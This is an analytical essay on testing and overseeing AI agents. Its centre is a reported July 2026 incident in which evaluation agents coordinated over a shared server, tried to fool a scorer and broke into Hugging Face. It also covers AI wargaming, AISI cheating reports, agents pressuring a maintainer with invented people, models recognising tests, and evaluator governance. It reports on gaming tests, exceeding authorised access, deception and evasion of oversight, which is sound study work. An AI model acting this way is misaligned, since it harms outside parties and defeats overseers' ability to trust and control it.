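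The AI auditor had usually spotted the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 1.0 for misbehaviour and the rest score 0.3, the average is 0.307. The researcher found many of the saboteurs' worst actions by reading conversations with high scores for "bizarre" behaviour. That category is useful for finding surprises because nobody has to name the harm in advance. But the test was easy in other respects, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs.

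A judge has more trouble with behaviour that nobody has defined. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, points out that many behaviours have no agreed standard of what is good. Scoring investigators has a similar weakness. *How good are slop vestigators* describes a test in which AI investigators had to work out what had happened on an obscure German wiki, and why, from records of AI agents' activity there. Most of the score was for coverage, meaning how many of 38 findings from a human report they recovered. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%. A true discovery that the human investigators had missed would not have counted towards coverage.

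### Language models as wargame players

Planners would like language models to suggest moves that human players miss. Kenneth Payne's tournament of simulated nuclear crises could not test this directly, because the models chose from a list of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that in 21 games and roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight actions that involved a concession, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which was picked 45 times.

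Panda and Reddie (2026) replied in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between models provide evidence about models, and very little about how people would behave in a crisis. They attributed the aggression to the models' training data. Strategists have published a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and mostly keep their doubts to private meetings.

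In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest another explanation, that the aim of a game matters more than the models' disposition. They ran their own games about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, in which the models described moves in their own words and set their own aims. Both sides found ways out of the crisis, even after the designers gave red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times.

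Payne's results also suggest that the situation matters. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Panda and Reddie's explanation could still be right, because training may determine how a model responds to an aim or a deadline. League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's mainly in letting players invent moves and giving them no set aim. Running all four combinations of these conditions many times with the same models could separate their effects.

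Few studies compare models directly with people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last fault would be serious in a red cell.

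The best evidence that models can suggest new moves comes from a small game run by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with the help of AI assistants. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. That was probably three people out of four, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The survey did not establish whether the suggestions were good or whether another player had already thought of them.

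Giving a model a different character does not guarantee different ideas. In an earlier trial of Snow Globe, assistants designed for individual players behaved surprisingly alike. The small model behind them tended to favour diplomacy, even when its assigned character did not. This is the opposite of the bias in Payne's tournament. A planner would therefore need to test the particular model instead of assuming that AI is aggressive or peaceful.

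Snow Globe's designers think a model's tendency to make things up can be an advantage in a wargame, which needs events that nobody planned. But an invented move still has to be possible. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that when NATO tested models in a wargame in November 2025, games played entirely by AI produced a coherent story, but the procedure broke down. Giving the models more structured rules helped a good deal. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to help a human red team think through an enemy's responses and to help controllers judge unusual moves. A game should probably use a different model for each job, or better still have a person judge the moves, since a model may accept its own mistakes as plausible.

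### Familiar stories and independent lists

Human players also have habits. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games over nearly four years. Players stole AI models or technical secrets in nearly every game. Those playing companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate. The facilitators also noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents from different parties.

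These patterns are useful warnings, but some of them come from the game's design. The game begins with rivals competing to build the same technology, so it is not surprising that they race. The lessons also rest on the facilitators' recollections, which an outside expert collected in structured interviews, and the facilitators' views shifted as they ran the games.

Planners can use the overlap between two lists of moves to estimate how many moves both lists missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a staff lists 30 workable enemy moves, a model lists 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimate is:

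total moves = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different moves, so about 12 are still missing. But the method assumes that the lists are independent. A model trained on the strategists the staff have read will tend to list the same moves. If the overlap rises to 18, the estimated total falls to about 33, of which the lists contain 32. The search then looks almost complete because the staff and the model miss the same moves. For the port game, a retired harbour pilot would probably write a better second list.

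## Agents that acted outside their test in July 2026

Auditing games and automated audits depend on the model staying inside an environment that testers control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. To measure the most its models could do, it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products and let some work for days. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two staff members of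 the evaluation group METR and a scientist from Redwood Research.

### What the agents did

The evaluation's design relied on three assumptions that did not hold: that each agent worked alone, that its task had a solution, and that the scorer took no part in the contest.

The agents installed software from a shared server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task began using the server to leave messages, and others soon found them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face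 announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents with it on 20 July.

The agents didn't need to do any of this to get a high score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check that they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, but they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding records that showed how the scorer worked. (Words such as "expected" and "hope" describe what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain their actions.)

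Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The labels can't establish which motive mattered more, because most agents had both and the investigators had little time to check the labelling.

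### Tasks that nobody could solve

ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot exploit 30–40% of its target programs through the specified flaw. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

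(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The creators' estimate implies 270 to 360 impossible tasks, well above 198. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it, so models may have "solved" some tasks that had no legitimate solution.

Agents usually finish solvable tasks, but when a task is impossible, they keep trying until their budget runs out, and their attempts tend to get stranger. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board.

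Similar incidents had already happened in training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach, and it tried to get internet access through the software server. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server to ask if anyone had it.

### Had anyone thought of it?

An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the server, which also cleared the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the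 response did not yet understand the board's significance.

Outsiders had also given warnings. On the day the evaluations resumed, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, who had watched a model "trying to escape" its test environment. Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems when given a task that was accidentally impossible. AISI's report came too late to warn OpenAI, but AISI points out that people had reported such cheating more than a year before.

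People therefore already knew that agents might cheat or try to escape. At the start of May, probably nobody had imagined that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves into a group, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of it by the end of the month. Hugging Face was not an entirely new target either. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents in training had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though perhaps nobody noticed at the time.

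The incident was mostly a discounted surprise. The failures came at reporting and action, the last two of the five stages between an idea and a changed plan. As before Pearl Harbor, some people close to the danger knew about it, but the people in charge did not grasp how serious it was.

### Players who study the umpire

Wargame players also study their umpires. A student at Newport who knew the damage tables well could choose tactics that the tables favoured. But players normally accept that the umpires' office is off limits, even when it is unlocked. In the port game, hiring away the tug crews is inventive play. The July agents acted more like a red cell that breaks into the controllers' office to learn how they will rule on tugs, then breaks into the company next door to look for old game reports.

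Downes-Martin advised wargamers to study controllers as players. Designers of AI evaluations similarly need to study the scorer from the position of an agent trying to beat it. Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI's scorer worked might have prevented the attack, but it would not have produced a sound test. The agents would probably have submitted their flags on the first night, and OpenAI might have mistaken the results for skill.

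### Failed containment or a bad disposition

On one reading, the incident was an engineering failure. Thousands of agents shared a server that was not designed to keep its users apart and had security flaws its makers did not know about. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitor, which it has since improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

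Anthropic's experience also supports this reading. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had breached real organisations. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. Ward concludes that these companies cannot contain the models they test. A handful of cases is too few to support that conclusion, but a rate of one run in 23,500 offers little reassurance when a developer carries out hundreds of thousands of runs.

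Poor containment let the agents get out, and their training may help explain why they tried. OpenAI found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, but the outside investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

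The best evidence of a disposition comes from a second case that July, because no barrier failed in it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Mistakes in the instructions had made some tasks look impossible, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. However, AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

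These counts overstate how often agents independently chose to misbehave. Most of AISI's cases came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused what it had left online. The 700 agents at OpenAI also read one another's messages. If r is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, then n agents provide about as much evidence as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

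With 700 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the answer is about ten. (The 0.1 is invented.)

Both readings are partly right. The evidence is good that several current models will sometimes go far outside a task to complete it, but it says little about how often they would do so elsewhere. Nor does a hundredfold reduction remove the problem. Suppose 1% of agents would start attacking infrastructure on their own, and better safeguards cut this to 0.01%. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one still does it is:

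1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The July message board began with one agent asking for help.

### Would it happen outside a test?

To decide whether the behaviour was a test artefact, evaluators need to know which features of the test produced it and whether those features exist elsewhere.

| Feature of the July test | In ordinary use | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Common, for example when a file is missing | Unsolved tasks dominated the message board |
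| Very long working time | Less common so far | Agents that reasoned for longer were likelier to join the board |
| Many agents sharing a server | Plausible in a large company | Sharing let them pool their discoveries |
| Safeguards switched off | Not in OpenAI's public products | Restoring the public setup greatly reduced attacks |
| A scorer to satisfy | Less direct | Nearly all the agents studied wanted to know about the scorer |

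Evaluators can rerun the tasks with one feature changed, as the naval expert did in 2002 by counting the sunken ships again without one kind of missile. If agents stop attacking other systems only when the scorer is removed, the behaviour is probably specific to tests. If they also attack other systems during solvable tasks, as some did at AISI, the behaviour is more likely to recur.

The features may also work together. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to search, and the shared server gave them something to find, so removing either might have prevented the attack. Testing every combination of five features takes 32 versions (2⁵), which is too many for a large wargame but feasible for an automated evaluation, provided the containment is better than it was in July.

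### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes such comparisons harder to interpret. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly knew they were in an evaluation, and this did not restrain them. AISI cannot yet say whether its agents thought the people they were deceiving were real.

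*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. It used 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a useful result or to measure the model's performance. The model's score for each record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

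The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real exchange, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones, so later releases may well score higher.

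Models of every family judged exchanges involving Claude to be more realistic than those involving GPT or Gemini, so a different mix of records could change these figures and the ranking. The test measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can may never consider the question unprompted.

Evidence on whether models act on this recognition is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers altered models' internal signals of test awareness. This changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions can miss cases of recognition. Frequent mentions can still make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator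 that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often.

Evaluators may catch a model that recognizes tests imperfectly. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks an exchange is real, and it mistakes one test in five for real use. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But tests from the same developer often share features that reveal them as tests, so they are not independent, and a cautious model could wait until it was almost certain that an exchange was real.

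### Lessons from malware

Computer security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run malicious software, or malware, on an isolated computer to see what it does, but some malware checks for signs of this and behaves harmlessly until it reaches a real victim. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues argued in *Evasive Intelligence* (March 2026) that AI evaluators should prepare for the same thing. They do not claim that AI agents are malicious, but they consider evasion plausible once an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings, and is under pressure to appear safe.

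They advise evaluators to list what an agent could notice about the test and what it would gain by acting differently. Evaluators should run the same tasks in several versions of the setup and report the worst result. They can also let the agent use realistic copies of working systems in which irreversible actions have no effect. If the agent starts examining the test setup, evaluators should treat this as a warning sign and restrict its access. After release, they should repeat the tests without notice.

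Of this advice, treating probing as a warning sign would have helped most in July, because agents had been exploring the server for two months. Other parts deal with concealment, which was a smaller problem. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and although some falsified parts of their records to fool the scorer, they rarely seemed to be hiding from people. Aonzo and colleagues also mention malware that attacks the isolated computer itself, which is a closer parallel. Realistic copies of outside systems would not help much against an agent that can break out of them.

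Evaluators also need to be careful when reporting the worst result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the setup, and evaluators try ten versions with 20 runs each. There is a 54% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15% or more by luck. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by running the worst version again before reporting its rate.

### Is it worth analysing incidents in advance?

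In *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, Valentine (2026) doubts that much of the thinking about how to respond to future incidents is useful. The essay, posted on LessWrong in November, criticises a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris about what a developer should do after catching a model trying to escape. Greenblatt later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Valentine considers the post remarkably prescient but cannot see how it could have helped. A wrong analysis is no use, Valentine argues, and even correct advice, such as looking for other escape attempts, will seem obvious to the people handling the incident because they will have far better evidence by then. Valentine argues that wargames are useful when they inform present decisions.

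This argument is persuasive about advice to investigators, because by late July OpenAI's staff didn't need to be told to read the logs. But it holds only if people with direct evidence know what to do, and the events of 27 June are a good counterexample. The responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board, and the staff on call still let the run continue. If there had been a rule to pause related runs and look for other agents outside their limits whenever one was caught, it might have stopped the experiments eleven days before the July board appeared.

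OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, though it could have done so in 2024. When an alert of the highest severity arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This reply accepts Valentine's standard, since the 2024 post could have helped only if someone had used it to set a rule or a budget, or to authorize people to stop a run. Valentine suspects that the people at AI companies who could do this do not read such posts. They might learn more from a short game in which on-call staff receive the 27 June alert, with no hint that it matters, and must decide whether they are allowed to stop the run.

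## Who sets the scope, scoring and publication of an AI evaluation

OpenAI chose the scorer for its July tests, switched off some safeguards and kept the agents' records. Afterwards it decided which of those records outsiders could read. The controllers of Millennium Challenge had similar powers, but they worked for a command that was testing ideas, whereas an AI developer is usually testing something it intends to sell.

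### Seven powers

| Power | Millennium Challenge 2002 | A developer testing its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat model | The command chose the concepts and wrote the enemy general's character | The developer chooses which harms to look for |
| Granting access | Controllers decided which weapons red could use | The developer decides whether outsiders can run the model, read its reasoning or search its training data |
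| Setting the conditions | Controllers restricted when red could attack | The developer chooses the tools, working time and safeguards |
| Scoring | Controllers overruled a naval expert's count of lost ships | The developer supplies the scoring program or judge |
| Setting the threshold | Nobody defined failure beforehand | The developer writes it into its own safety policy |
| Deciding on release | The command recommended concepts to the Pentagon | The developer's leaders decide |
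| Approving publication | The command kept its report private for about a decade | The developer can often remove private information from outsiders' reports |

A developer has good reasons to keep some of these powers. Before release, it may be the only organisation with both the model and the computers to run it, and its staff know best how to bring out the model's full ability. But the developer loses money if the result is bad.

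The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps the final decisions about a dangerous model's safeguards inside the company. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The company can also rewrite the policy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI did so in August 2026. The company considered the original, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. That is plausible, since few people in 2023 were planning for hundreds of agents using a secret message board. Still, outsiders most need to compare the old and new rules when a model has just reached a limit.

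### One model, two scores

A developer can greatly change a result by changing only the test conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to find the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The adapted setup uses features that the developer designed for its model to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

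| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard score compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted score measures how well one model does with its maker's own tools, which is closer to what a customer would get. Someone who saw only the adapted scores would think the newer model had hardly improved, because the older one had already reached the top of the scale. The standard scores differ by 7.6 points, although some of that difference could come from better note-taking.

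The gap also depends on other settings, such as reasoning effort. The adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. Each September figure in the table is the best of six effort levels for that setup, and the two best scores came from different levels.

The adapted setup became official after a dispute. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning the test in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the official setup. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was publishing both scores with labels, but people still mixed them up. The Next Web's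 *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a popular comparison between the new model's 99.9% and the old one's 7.8%, which credits the model with gains that came partly from the setup.

Both sides had a reasonable case, and publishing two labelled scores was the right answer. A developer advertising a model wants the setup that produces 100%. In a test of dangerous abilities, though, a developer hoping to stay below a safety threshold has a reason to settle for the setup that produces 70.3%. If the threshold were 80%, the choice of setup would determine whether the model needed more safeguards. An evaluator worried about misuse should generally use the higher score, because criminals can also use good tools.

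### The terms of METR's investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI said it chose these dates because an agent first gained administrator access to the shared software server on 26 June, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account supports the second date, but the investigators could not check the first.

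The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, why, and whether they concealed it. OpenAI asked for the one about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was likely to shift some blame from the model to the test, but the question was a good one because the impossible tasks mattered a great deal. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

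The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps, it supplied a much larger set. To test whether this set was complete, they chose 100 messages at random from the board and searched the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period. This was a clever way to check a company's selection of evidence, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

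They could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In exchange, they could describe these terms and state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation. They reported that OpenAI had not done so, except where noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

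In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

Critics objected that three people with a week's access and a list of agreed questions could not properly investigate an incident this large. Some argued that a report is not independent if the company can redact it and decide whether the investigators ever return. Others thought the investigators should have refused the terms, or that governments should require outside investigations like those that follow air crashes.

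METR accepted terms that fell short of its own standard. A day before agreeing to them, it had called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI gave it most of the records and some of the interviews. But METR had also argued that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The investigators valued seeing the evidence while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and they wanted to encourage other companies to open their records.

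Accepting was probably right, because refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The report also includes facts that embarrass the company, such as that the scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to fool. It is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI's influence on the report's tone is harder to judge. METR wrote of an earlier report, in May 2026, that companies could approve the release of private evidence but "had no editorial control". Even without that control, a company may affect the wording because it can decline the next investigation.

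### What developers promise, and what the law requires

Most developers' promises about testing are vague. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

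The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. The raters also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by imitating one another, but better evaluation may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because their policies focused on familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Some had weakened their commitments without publishing a list of changes or the reasons for them.

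These ratings cover written promises, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. The raters also used their own judgement, and compared a young industry with older ones that have had decades of accidents to learn from. The exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap on unknown risks is more persuasive because it appears at nearly every company and matches the focus on familiar risks that Yu and colleagues found in benchmarks.

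Some of these promises now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's 2025 law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. It is unclear what counts as a breach, and a vague promise is hard to break. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give their policies to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document setting out how its practices fit both sets of rules.

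Outside evaluators have gained less. SB-53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a danger, but METR's investigators were not OpenAI employees. The AI Act lets European regulators demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, but a research group that wants to investigate an incident on its own still generally needs the company's permission.

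### A model that OpenAI held back

In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, no bad result led a developer to withhold a model. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026) reported that the company had dropped plans to release it in October. Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help.

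*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NPR, described the release of OpenAI's latest model as delayed rather than scrapped. It quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

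A developer can therefore act on its own bad results, even to its own disadvantage. But the circumstances made this easier than usual. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. It also had a recent product to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Acting on bad results will be harder for a company that has no other new model and is behind a rival, when nobody outside is watching.

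The comparison with a predecessor is worth copying. A company can dispute how much deception is acceptable, but it is harder to explain away a model that deceives people more than the last one did. However, a new model can look good simply because its predecessor was bad.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress tried to solve a similar conflict of interest in weapons testing. The American armed forces want new weapons to succeed, and they run many of the tests. After failures such as rifles jamming in Vietnam, Congress created an independent office in 1983 to oversee this testing. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and its public annual reports describe weapons' faults.

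On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%. In his memorandum, he predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The best-documented effects are those reported in a GAO audit of June 2026, which Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes in a letter from members of Congress opposed to the cuts. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

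Some staff had to cover kinds of weapons they knew little about. For about two months, they also lacked access to a central store of test data, because the contractor that managed it had lost its role. GAO concluded that the cuts had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". By the end of July 2026, the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. None of this shows that the cuts have caused a particular faulty weapon to reach troops, but such a weapon would be harder to identify with fewer testers.

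The law creating the Pentagon's testing office was still in force, but Defense Secretary Hegseth could cut the office's staff without a repeal. Two months earlier, he had ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. An independent AI tester would need protected funding and its own copies of the data, as well as a legal right to exist. METR has less protection than the Pentagon's testers had, since its access in August depended on an invitation.

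### Which safeguards are practical

Fixing the criteria in advance takes very little work. Before a test, the developer writes down what result would stop a release. It must also specify the setup, because a threshold of 80% means little if the same model scores 70% with one setup and 100% with another. The criteria can't be completely rigid. If testers discover that a fifth of the tasks are impossible, they should change the test, even if they have already seen some results.

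For that reason, a log of changes is probably the best first step. Each entry should give the old rule, the new one, the reason for the change, and whether the person who made it had already seen the score. The controllers in 2002 could have kept such a log, and Van Riper's report became valuable largely because he reconstructed one. A developer can keep parts of the log private for security and still let an auditor read all of it.

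ARC Prize has shown that a separate scorer is practical for many tests, but someone has to fund it. Its twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, six on each setup, cost about $360,000. If the developer provides the money or computing, it should commit the full amount before anyone knows the results. Tests involving biological weapons or undisclosed security flaws are harder to give to a separate scorer, because few outsiders can safely hold the answers. A government institute could score those tests.

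Developers will probably resist a red team's right to publish dissent more than the other three rights. They have legitimate reasons to remove passwords, unrepaired flaws and trade secrets from a report, but they may also hold back bad news. Suppose outsiders evaluate 100 models and find serious problems in 30. If developers allow publication of all 70 favourable reports but only 10 of the others, readers will see problems in 10 of 80 reports, or 12.5%, instead of 30%. A public register that listed each evaluation when it started would at least show readers that 20 reports were missing.

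A workable agreement would let the developer remove specific kinds of information but not conclusions, and would send disagreements to a third party. The evaluators could add a signed dissent, and the agreement would set a date for publishing it. Van Riper was free to write his dissent in 2002, but it had no set publication date and took 22 years to reach the public.
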